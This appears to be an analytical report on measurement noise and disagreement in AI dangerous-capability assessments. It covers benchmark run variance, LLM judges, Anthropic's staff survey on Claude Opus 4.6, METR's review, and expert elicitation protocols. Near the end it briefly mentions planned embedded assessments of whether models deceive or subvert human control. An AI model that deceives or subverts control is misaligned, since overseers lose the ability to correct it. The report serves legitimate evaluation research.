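A correlation of 0.78 leaves room for a lot of occasion noise. When one assessor rates a set of cases twice, the two sets of ratings share the case effects and the assessor's stable pattern, so the expected correlation is:

(C + S) / (C + S + O)

The invented example with three assessors and four models has C = 152, S = 40 and O = 8, which gives a correlation of 0.96. If those assessors were only as steady as Ashton's average professional, O would be 54, and occasion noise would be the largest component, ahead of stable pattern noise (40) and level noise (25). This comparison is only a rough guide, because the correlation depends on how much the cases differ. The correlation also misses any change that raises or lowers all of an assessor's ratings equally.

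The mammogram study was better designed to measure occasion noise, because the 102 radiologists did not know that some cases in the second set were repeats. All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so every changed diagnosis included one error. The 13 spine readers saw all 300 X-rays again, and their median accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, so some of their changes may have been improvements.

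In both sets, individual experts changed their minds most often on cases that divided the experts as a group. Litvinova and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which similar experts each draw on a random sample of the clues in a case. If a share P of them reach one diagnosis, an expert who draws a fresh sample months later will give a different answer with probability 2P(1 − P), which is 18% when the experts split 90 to 10 and 50% when they split evenly. If capability assessors behave the same way, their verdicts will be least repeatable for models near a threshold.

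Litvinova and colleagues suggest asking for a second assessment when an expert lacks confidence in the first, and keeping the one the expert is more confident about. This worked better than choosing between them at random. But consistent experts were not always accurate. When most experts misread a mammogram, the more they agreed on the wrong diagnosis, the more likely each was to repeat it.

Experts can also rate consistently over time and still disagree with one another. In the cardiac arrest study, ratings hardly changed on the retest, but three of the 38 experts differed from the group's median by about one level on average, one rating lower and two rating higher.

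The elicitation study is closest in method to the surveys that produce AI risk estimates, and its result is the least encouraging. Only three of the four experts answered the second time. One of them skipped questions, and the other two gave some answers that contradicted their other answers. They may have misunderstood the questionnaire, which came by post, and with three people the interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

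No published study appears to have asked the same experts to rate the same model's dangerous capabilities a second time without seeing their first ratings. The size of human occasion noise in these ratings is therefore unknown, and any estimate has to come from other fields.

### Answer format and question order

An assessor's answer can also change because the question is asked differently. A response format that everyone always uses creates a bias shared by all assessors, but if the format differs between surveys, its effect can be mistaken for a change of mind or a difference between groups.

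The largest known format effect on estimates of AI catastrophe comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in "1 in X" after reading examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the answers as much as the format did. Specialists who already have a number in mind may be less susceptible to these effects than the public.

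AI researchers' forecasts of dates also depend on how the question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) sometimes asked for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, such as 50%, and sometimes for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. The two formats are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers to every prediction question. The survey team averaged the two. A later survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also gave different wordings to random groups but kept each person to one framing throughout. That design measures the average effect of the wording, but not how much any individual's answer would have changed.

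Comparisons between surveys are harder to interpret. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median answer to one question, on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the question to the audience of a talk at Harvard, who chose from ranges instead of writing a number. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% range. The ranges may have raised the answers, but the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, the wording was slightly different, and two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

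There is less evidence on question order. In SaferAI's pilot, some experts said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had inclined them to raise each estimate. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) shows how to measure such an effect, although its subject was media habits. Google's AI model Gemini answered a questionnaire as 1,144 invented people. Up to 14% of the answers to an item changed between passes when the questions stayed in the same order, and up to 32% changed when the order was random. Without the fixed-order passes, all of the 32% might have been attributed to question order.

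### Telling noise from an update

A changed rating is noise only if nothing relevant has changed between the two occasions, and in AI something relevant usually has changed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analysed answers from 241 models in November 2026, and about half of those models had been released in the previous eight months. An assessor who rates "the best current model" in March and again in November is therefore rating two different cases.

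Assessors may change their ratings of an unchanged model because they have learned something. Suppose five assessors each rate a model twice, three months apart, and a new uplift trial is published in between. Their estimates rise by 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 percentage points. The average rise is 10 points, and the variance of the five changes is 10. Each change contains the occasion errors of two ratings, so the estimate of O is half that variance, or 5. Independent noise of this size would typically move the average of five changes by only 1.4 points, so the assessors were probably responding to something in common.

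The ratings may have changed because of the trial, or because of an alarming news story that gave assessors no new information about the model. The estimate of O may also be too high, because assessors can reasonably draw different lessons from the same trial. A comparison group that re-rated the model without seeing the trial would help separate these effects. The same problem affects before-and-after surveys at public talks and the changed answers in Anthropic's staff survey.

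The cleaner approach is to keep the evidence fixed. Assessors again receive the same transcripts and scores for the same version of the model, mixed with other cases so that they are less likely to recognise it, with instructions to disregard later developments. They may not fully manage this, because someone who has since read that novices with AI failed in the laboratory can't easily judge an old virology score as they did before.

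### Scores that vary between runs

Rating frozen files misses another source of variation, because the tests might have produced different files. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of programming tasks. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness.

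Variation of that size could affect a capability verdict. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.81 on a virology task where Anthropic's threshold for a notable result is 0.80. If that score varies as much as the programming scores do, another run could easily have fallen below the threshold. Anthropic did not rely on that score alone, so a lower score would not necessarily have changed the verdict.

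Scores also depend on the computers that run the test. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic compared setups for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which models write code, install software and run programs. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources, which is more than the gap between some of the top models on the leaderboard. A model that finds the right solution can still fail if the machine runs out of memory or time.

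Setting resource limits is partly a choice about what to measure, since an attacker may also have limited computing power. But a developer that upgrades its servers between two assessments could mistake the resulting rise in scores for a more capable model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later followed Anthropic's method. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results. This version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

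Correcting a benchmark can have an even larger effect. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 AI agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking (the rank correlation between the old and new versions was 0.958). The defects could therefore have changed whether an agent was judged to have crossed a threshold, even though they mattered little for choosing the best agent.

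Models' answers can also change with the wording of a question. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents ask before acting. It presented the same 48 questions in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that gave the same answer on repeated trials also tended to vary less across formats (a rank correlation of −0.73 between consistency and the largest shift). The worst format differed from model to model, so no single correction would work for all of them.

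### Total evaluation error

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to these sources together. The result, which Messing calls total evaluation error, separates the effects of the test items, the prompt wording, the temperature, the AI model that acts as judge, the interactions between pairs of these, and the variation that remains when everything is repeated exactly.

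The main safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests. Three AI judges decided whether 141 answers from four models were safe, using five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The judges rated what the models wrote, not their dangerous capabilities. They largely agreed about how often the answers were safe but disagreed about which ones were. The interaction between items and judges, which is called stable pattern noise when the assessors are human, accounted for 43.9% of the variance. Prompt wording accounted for about 4% and temperature for less than 5%.

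Using a weaker model as one of the judges does not seem to explain the disagreement. In a separate check, the item-by-judge share was 60.6% with three frontier models as judges and 23.8% with the original mixed set. The exact shares should be treated with caution because the judges called 94% of the answers safe, so a few borderline cases largely determined the result. The shares also depend on the scale used, and the 43.9% became 87% on a log-odds scale.

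By contrast, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between items made up 43.4% of the variance and prompt wording 0.5%. An answer key determines whether each answer is correct, so the scores did not depend on a judge.

In Messing's decision study, adding items reduces the error from item differences and from the item-by-judge interaction. It doesn't reduce the error from the main effect of prompt wording, which shrinks only when the test uses more wordings. Messing treats temperature, the judge model and the scoring method as choices rather than samples, and recommends reporting how much the result depends on them.

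Suppose a model passes 90% of the items on a benchmark, and its score has a standard deviation of 2 points across different wordings of the instructions. The table compares the usual standard error, which accounts only for variation between items, with one that also accounts for variation in wording.

| Items | Usual standard error | With prompt wording included |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |
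| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.0 points |

The usual figure is nearly right with 100 items but far too small with 10,000, because adding items does not reduce the uncertainty about wording. Messing found the same problem in the real data. Intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so 80% of the time in the safety example, and 49% of the time when AI judges rated political ideology on a five-point scale.

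Repeating identical runs was often a poor use of money. In the safety example, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 3%.

### One question to 241 models

Kauk's study shows how much AI raters vary between runs when they estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, rather than the capabilities of a particular model. Each of the 241 models answered the extinction question from a survey of AI researchers five times at every reasoning setting the model offered. At default settings, the models' average answers had a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 among the 1,321 researchers who had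 answered the same question.

Individual runs varied more than those averages suggest. Kauk reports an ICC of 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five. The calculation treats the models as the cases, so the ICC measures how reliably the answers distinguish one model from another, not agreement about the risk. If every model gave the same average answer, the ICC would be near zero.

Combining the two results gives a standard deviation of roughly 4.2 points between models and 4.0 points between runs of the same model. These estimates are rough because the ICC covers all the reasoning settings, while the 4.6 points cover only the defaults. If we treat the models as assessors of a single case, occasion noise makes up nearly half of the system noise. The rest is level noise and stable pattern noise, which can't be separated using only one question. The researchers each answered once,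 so their much larger spread can't be divided in this way.

Language models are easy to retest because a new conversation normally starts with no memory of the last one. Some of the variation between runs may still come from the infrastructure, since about a quarter of the models answered through more than one hosting company. All the runs used the same English wording of the question, so the ICC of 0.85 doesn't measure how well the answers would hold up in another format. They may not hold up well, because DelegationBench found format effects and Hung found low consistency across question formats.

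### Why a repeatable rater can still be wrong

Averaging many runs of one model reduces its occasion noise but not its bias. If a model's answers vary around 10% and the true probability is 2%, the average of a thousand runs will still be about 10%. Setting the temperature to zero can hide the variation without removing the error.

Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Messing tested this on 50 AI answers about state institutions. Nine people had judged which country each answer favoured. On average, a single combination of prompt, AI judge and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%, so most of the disagreement remained. Some of it may be human error, but the AI judges could also share a bias that averaging cannot reduce. SaferAI's simulated cyber experts could also share a bias, because one model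 played them all.

The models in Kauk's study probably drew on a common source. The explanations in 18% of the answers referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and published estimates of AI risk may have been in the training data. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. Newer models might agree more because they understand the risk better, or because their training data and methods have become more alike.

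The answer also depended on the choice of rater, with more expensive models tending to give higher estimates. Kauk estimates that a typical model would give 7.0% if it cost $0.03 per million input tokens and 13.2% if it cost $16. More expensive models are usually more capable, but their estimates are not necessarily closer to the truth. Kauk suggests testing models trained without the published estimates to find out how much of the 10% comes from repeating what people have written.

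## When a lab and outside evaluators assess the same model

Labs and outside evaluators rarely publish enough about one model to show exactly where their assessments differ. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is an exception. Anthropic concluded that the model could not automate the company's research, and METR reviewed the evidence for that conclusion point by point.

### The survey of 16 staff

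Anthropic's capability threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their own field within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's work on long tasks).

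Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the last five individually because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as none out of 16.

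That result was slightly wrong because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, as METR (2026) objected in the original version of its review. One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but that does not show what they thought about the actual question. The other 15 ended below 50%.

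The first and final answers give very different impressions of staff opinion. If the 16 were a random sample, the first answers, five of them high, would give a 95% interval of 11% to 59% for the share of technical staff who would answer that way. The final answers, with none high out of 15, would give an interval of 0% to 22%.

The staff were also rating different cases, because each was thinking of their own field. Someone who maintains servers and someone who designs experiments could give opposite answers and both be right, so some of the spread in the first answers may reflect real differences between jobs. The survey covered only one model, so it can't separate level noise from pattern noise.

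### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the updated version, which assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscounted answer. METR called an objection "significant" if it introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "minor" if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion. The last column of the table restates METR's objections to the survey in variance decomposition terms, which METR did not use.

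| Objection | METR's rating | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "<50%" | Significant | Hides level noise and pattern noise |
| Staff may be poorly calibrated about AI's effect on their work | Significant | Shared bias, plus level noise if some are further off than others |
| The wording suggested a low answer | Minor | Mostly shared bias |
| Anthropic followed up only the high answers | Minor | Lowers the average and the apparent spread |
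| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Makes every estimate less precise |

The coarse options matter most for measuring disagreement. A respondent who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 respondents had ticked that box, measured agreement would have been perfect, and Cohen's kappa would have been undefined, because chance agreement would also be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero. The answers are also of little use to a cautious decision-maker who would act at a probability of 10%, who couldn't tell from them whether any of the 16 put the chance above that. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

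Every respondent saw the same wording. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level out or in, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. If this wording lowered everyone's answers equally, variance decomposition can't detect the resulting bias because everyone shares it. Giving a random half of the staff a neutral version could reveal it.

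METR's doubts about calibration come from its own research on AI and productivity. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools. METR was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time using a model could judge how much better it would perform with improved tools.

METR also made two significant objections to the argument built on the survey. The first was that Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator of dangerous research in other fields without explicitly arguing for this. The second was that Anthropic had assumed a model that can't fully automate research is not yet dangerous in this way. METR pointed out that a model could run all the experiments and analyse the results while humans chose the overall direction, and that this alone could greatly speed up AI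 progress.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support that conclusion. METR relied on its own tests and on the fact that the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed, but a comparison of the two verdicts would not show this.

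### Why the changed answers do not measure occasion noise

At least four staff members, a quarter of the assessors, changed their answers. That fraction does not measure how inconsistent the assessors were on retest, because the 11 who had answered "unlikely" were never asked again and might also have changed their minds.

Following up only with the people who gave high answers also guarantees that any change in the count will be downwards. Suppose none of the 16 thinks the model could replace a researcher, but each has a 30% chance of giving a high answer on a given day, perhaps by misreading the question. About five will do so the first time. If the lab asks only those five again, the count will fall to one or two. If it asks all 16 again, about five will give high answers, though mostly not the same five. Occasion noise is the same in both cases, but the selective follow-up makes it look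 as if the staff have settled on a low answer.

The procedure also leaves some errors uncorrected. A respondent who thought replacement was likely but had a harder threshold in mind might have ticked "unlikely", and nobody would have contacted them to check.

The follow-up also took place under different conditions. The five discussed their answers with the people running the survey, who may have clarified the threshold. Some of the changes may therefore be corrected misreadings, which an analyst should not count as noise. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think the pressure was strong. To measure occasion noise, Anthropic would have had to send all 16 people the clarified question twice, some weeks apart.

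### Other surveys of Anthropic staff

Anthropic has also surveyed staff about other models. The table compares the Opus 4.6 survey with the two before it. In all three, Anthropic asked about automating a junior or entry-level researcher's work, but the Opus 4.6 survey explicitly allowed for three months of improvements to the model's tools.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Thought the model could replace a junior researcher | Reported gain in own productivity |
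|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | 0 | 15% to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | 0 | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of roles | 5 at first, 0 after follow-up | 30% to 700%, median 100%, mean 152% |

The mean gain fell from 220% to 152% between the last two surveys, even though the later one covered a newer model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the lower figures to the choice of respondents, since it had previously focused on the staff who used its models most. Heavy users may be more enthusiastic, or their work may benefit more. Either way, the surveys can't show how the two models compare, because both the model and the assessors changed. A single answer can also shift the mean considerably. If all 16 people gave an estimate for Opus 4.6 and only one of them answered 700%, the mean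 of the other 15 was about 115%.

By November 2026 the self-reported gains were much larger. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that its internal models were making them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that overall progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is a different measure because progress also depends on computing power for training and for experiments. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through better algorithms would require those algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find as progress continues. The staff's figure and METR's could therefore both be right, and an analyst who compared them directly would mistake a difference in what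 was measured for a disagreement.

Relative ratings, which compare a new model with an older one, avoid part of the problem. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the most capable model the company already had. If the same assessors judge both models, any general optimism or pessimism largely cancels out. But if they were wrong about the older model, a verdict that relies on that assessment will be wrong too.

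### When two organisations test one model

Two organisations can get different results for the same model because they set different tasks, draw out its abilities differently, score the attempts differently or interpret the same scores differently.

*Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024) reports how the US and UK AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for dangerous capabilities, using different tasks. On the US institute's 40 public hacking exercises, the model solved 32.5%, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On the apprentice-level exercises in the UK institute's set, most of which was private, it solved 36%, while the best comparison model solved 29%. The difference in tasks may explain why Sonnet was behind on the US exercises and ahead on the UK ones, but chance could too, since it solved only one fewer of the US exercises than the best comparison model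 (13 against 14).

A better way to study differences in method is to give every organisation the same model and tasks. The US, UK and Singaporean institutes tried this in a pilot exercise in late 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's general knowledge, multilingual performance and tendency to invent answers, so the results are not evidence about ratings of dangerous capabilities.

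The choice of task can reverse how two models rank, even within one lab. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 across Anthropic's suite of automated biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful and made slightly more critical errors. Two evaluators who each ran only one of these assessments could disagree about which model is more dangerous.

Capability elicitation can matter even more. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, the model had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Opus 4.6's best result with the standard scaffold was a 190-fold speed-up, but it reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours for a 300-fold one. An outside evaluator with only the standard scaffold would have put the model just below the 8-hour mark, while Anthropic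 knew it could pass the 40-hour mark.

Evaluators face the same difficulty with models from other companies. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 57.5% with a general-purpose harness and 64.7% with OpenAI's own software. A company comparing its own model with a rival's could easily underestimate the rival's model.

A lab and an outside evaluator can report different results from identical attempts if they score them differently. Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of the hacking exercises in Cybench when an exercise counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at every exercise, an evaluator who allows one attempt will report about 10%, and one who allows 30 will report about 96%, because the chance of failing 30 times in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The lower figure may be the right one for an attacker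 who will be caught after one failure, and the higher one for an attacker who can keep trying.

Differences in judgement are easiest to see when the reviewer has only the lab's own evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal report. Such differences are harder to isolate in METR's later investigation of Anthropic's research speed, because METR saw extensive other data as well as the private version of the company's risk report. METR noted that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

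The choice of which models to include can change an estimate. Mowshowitz reports a speed-up in Anthropic's progress of about 1.7 times in an earlier system card and about 1.9 times once recent internal models were added. Evaluators who can see only released models would tend to report the lower figure, even if they assessed those models well.

Published reviews may also understate disagreement if reviewers soften their objections before publication. Anthropic could veto the review of its February report, and METR sent the company a list of disagreements and a draft before publishing. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic made no redactions to the February review, and a lab's corrections can make a review more accurate.

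### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Berg and his co-authors treated each rating as a weighted sum of scores in different categories, such as carbon emissions or labour practices, and split the disagreement into three parts:

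- Scope: one agency counts a category that another ignores.
- Measurement: both count it but give the company different scores.
- Weights: both give the same score but differ on how much it matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

In an invented example of how the method could work for AI, two labs score the same model from 0 to 10 on skills relevant to biological risk and multiply each score by a weight.

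| Skill | Lab A's score and weight | Lab B's score and weight |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting experiments | 6 × 0.5 | 4 × 0.7 |
| Finding information | 8 × 0.3 | 8 × 0.3 |
| Designing molecules | 5 × 0.2 | Not counted |
| Total | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Lab A's total is 1.2 points higher. Only Lab A counts molecular design, which adds 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 point of scope disagreement.

To isolate the effect of measurement, the analyst applies the same weights to both labs' scores. Berg and colleagues estimated common weights by regression, but an average is enough here. The average weight for troubleshooting is 0.6, so the two-point difference in scores contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points. Finding information contributes nothing because the labs gave it the same score.

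The rest comes from weights. Lab A gives troubleshooting 0.1 less than the average weight, which lowers its total by 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. Lab B gives it 0.1 more, which raises its total by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Together these differences reduce Lab A's lead by 1.0 point, so the three parts sum to 1.0 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. The labs' different weights offset nearly half of their disagreement over scope and measurement. If the labs adopted common weights and changed nothing else, their totals would move further apart.

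The split between scope and measurement can be used alongside the one between level noise and pattern noise, since a difference in scope can produce either kind of noise. If Lab A counts a skill at which every model is equally good, its ratings will all be higher than the other lab's by the same amount, which is level noise. If the models vary in that skill, the gap between the labs will vary too, which is stable pattern noise. Differences in measurement can also include occasion noise.

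METR's disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 involved all three parts. METR thought the risk included research speeding up without full automation, which is a matter of scope. It doubted that the survey could measure what Anthropic wanted to know. It also gave less weight than Anthropic did to the survey, and more to the model's record in public use.

Labs' thresholds also differ in scope. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a very capable mid-career research engineer assistant. A model that needs close supervision might be an excellent assistant but unable to replace a researcher, so two assessors who agree about what it can do could still report that it has crossed OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

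Applying the full method to real labs would be difficult. Berg and colleagues could infer the agencies' weights because each agency had rated hundreds of companies. A lab publishes verdicts on a few models a year, often as a yes or no, and rarely rates another lab's models. The lab would therefore have to state its weights, or at least explain which test results could outweigh others.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave the company in individual categories. Lab staff who already believe a model is safe might likewise read every ambiguous transcript as reassuring. Adding more categories would not solve this, because the same opinion would affect all of them. It might be solved by having separate people grade each skill without seeing the other results.

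### What embedded assessors could compare

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and can use internal tools. It also reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

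This kind of access could remove some of the differences that make outside assessments hard to interpret. An evaluator who can use the lab's best scaffold and see its unreleased models is less likely to underestimate their capabilities. If the evaluator still disagrees with the lab, differences in judgement or definitions become more likely explanations.

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is the arrangement in which the lab and outside evaluators most clearly share evidence. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Researchers could compare what OpenAI and Transluce conclude from the same tests. This would be evidence about how assessors judge alignment tests, not how they rate dangerous capabilities.

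Apollo Research will send six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, including whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether such behaviour occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally. Apollo and Transluce will both examine alignment tests, but they will ask different questions and work for different lengths of time. To find out whether one is generally stricter, both would have to answer at least a few of the same questions about the same models.

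METR links the two companies because it is working at both. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR applied the same standard to the same question at Anthropic and OpenAI, researchers could compare each company's rating with METR's. Suppose Anthropic rated its risk 10 points lower than METR did, and OpenAI rated its own 30 points lower. METR's general severity would affect both gaps equally, so it could not explain the 20-point difference between them. Anthropic might be the stricter rater, or METR might have misjudged one of the companies. A second assessor working at both would help to distinguish these explanations.

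Limits on access could bring back some of the old problems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. If METR sees less at one company than at the other, its two ratings will rest on different kinds of evidence. Apollo has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which would help readers judge how far access affected its findings.

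Redactions also make it harder for others to check an assessor's judgement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of research speed, so a third party can compare the two organisations' conclusions but can't re-rate the same evidence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

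### What the STREAM standard requires

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, would reveal many of these differences without embedding anyone. It applies to chemical and biological tests and covers six areas: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the methods used to elicit capabilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the developer's interpretation.

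When two reports differ, a sample question and a description of the threat show whether the organisations were testing the same skill. Details of the model version, its safeguards and its tools show whether one organisation drew out more of the model's ability. The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty show whether the difference could be due to chance. A description of the human baseline shows who counted as an "expert" and how long they had, such as a specialist with a week or a student with an hour.

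STREAM also asks how long the relevant teams had to interpret the results and whether they disagreed. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic made a similar disclosure about a test outside STREAM's subject area, reporting that five staff had first given high answers. This helped METR question the claim that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

A developer could meet the standard by reporting that its graders disagreed, or by giving a single figure for their agreement. But calculating level noise and pattern noise requires each grader's score for each transcript, with an anonymous label that identifies the same grader across transcripts. For the Opus 4.6 survey, that would have meant publishing 16 people's answers before and after the follow-up, with one of the later answers left blank.

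## How elicitation protocols change each component

The organiser of an expert panel decides what the experts see before they answer, whether they talk to one another, and how their separate numbers are combined. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert knowledge into probabilities, distinguishes mathematical aggregation, in which experts answer separately and a formula combines their answers, from behavioural aggregation, in which they talk until they agree on an answer. The four best-known protocols use one or both of these methods.

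| Protocol | What experts see before their final answer | Route to one answer | Noise it should reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries of the panel's answers, ideally with reasons | Usually a mean or median | Level noise and stable pattern noise |
| IDEA | Each member's first answer, then a discussion | Usually a mean of private second answers | Stable pattern noise, especially from misread questions |
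| SHELF | Each member's first answer, then a discussion | A distribution the group agrees on | Stable pattern noise |
| Cooke's classical model | Nothing from the other experts | An average weighted by test performance | The influence of experts who are consistently wrong |

The last column gives expected effects, because researchers have rarely measured the components separately. None of the four protocols does much to reduce occasion noise in an individual expert's answers. Delphi and IDEA collect several answers from each person, but the organiser normally uses only the last one, so chance errors do not average out.

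### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts fill in a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends them a statistical summary of the answers, and they may revise their own. According to *Forecasting* (2020), the rounds continue until the panel reaches a consensus or nobody wants to make more changes. The experts never interact directly, which makes it hard for a senior member to dominate.

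An expert who sees that their estimates are above the panel's median on nearly every question may lower them all, which would reduce level noise. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' on one question may read a reason they had overlooked and revise that answer, which would reduce stable pattern noise. Experts who see only the numbers learn that others disagree but not why. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues conclude from earlier research that Delphi can improve accuracy but sometimes only makes the answers converge. Including the experts' reasons in the feedback seems important for improving accuracy.

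### The Delphi of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. The 272 experts rated broad risks, such as "dangerous capabilities" or "false information", not particular models. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

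For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses), over the next five years. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups and industries were and who was responsible for addressing the risk. In later rounds, they saw one another's anonymous reasons and histograms of the panel's answers.

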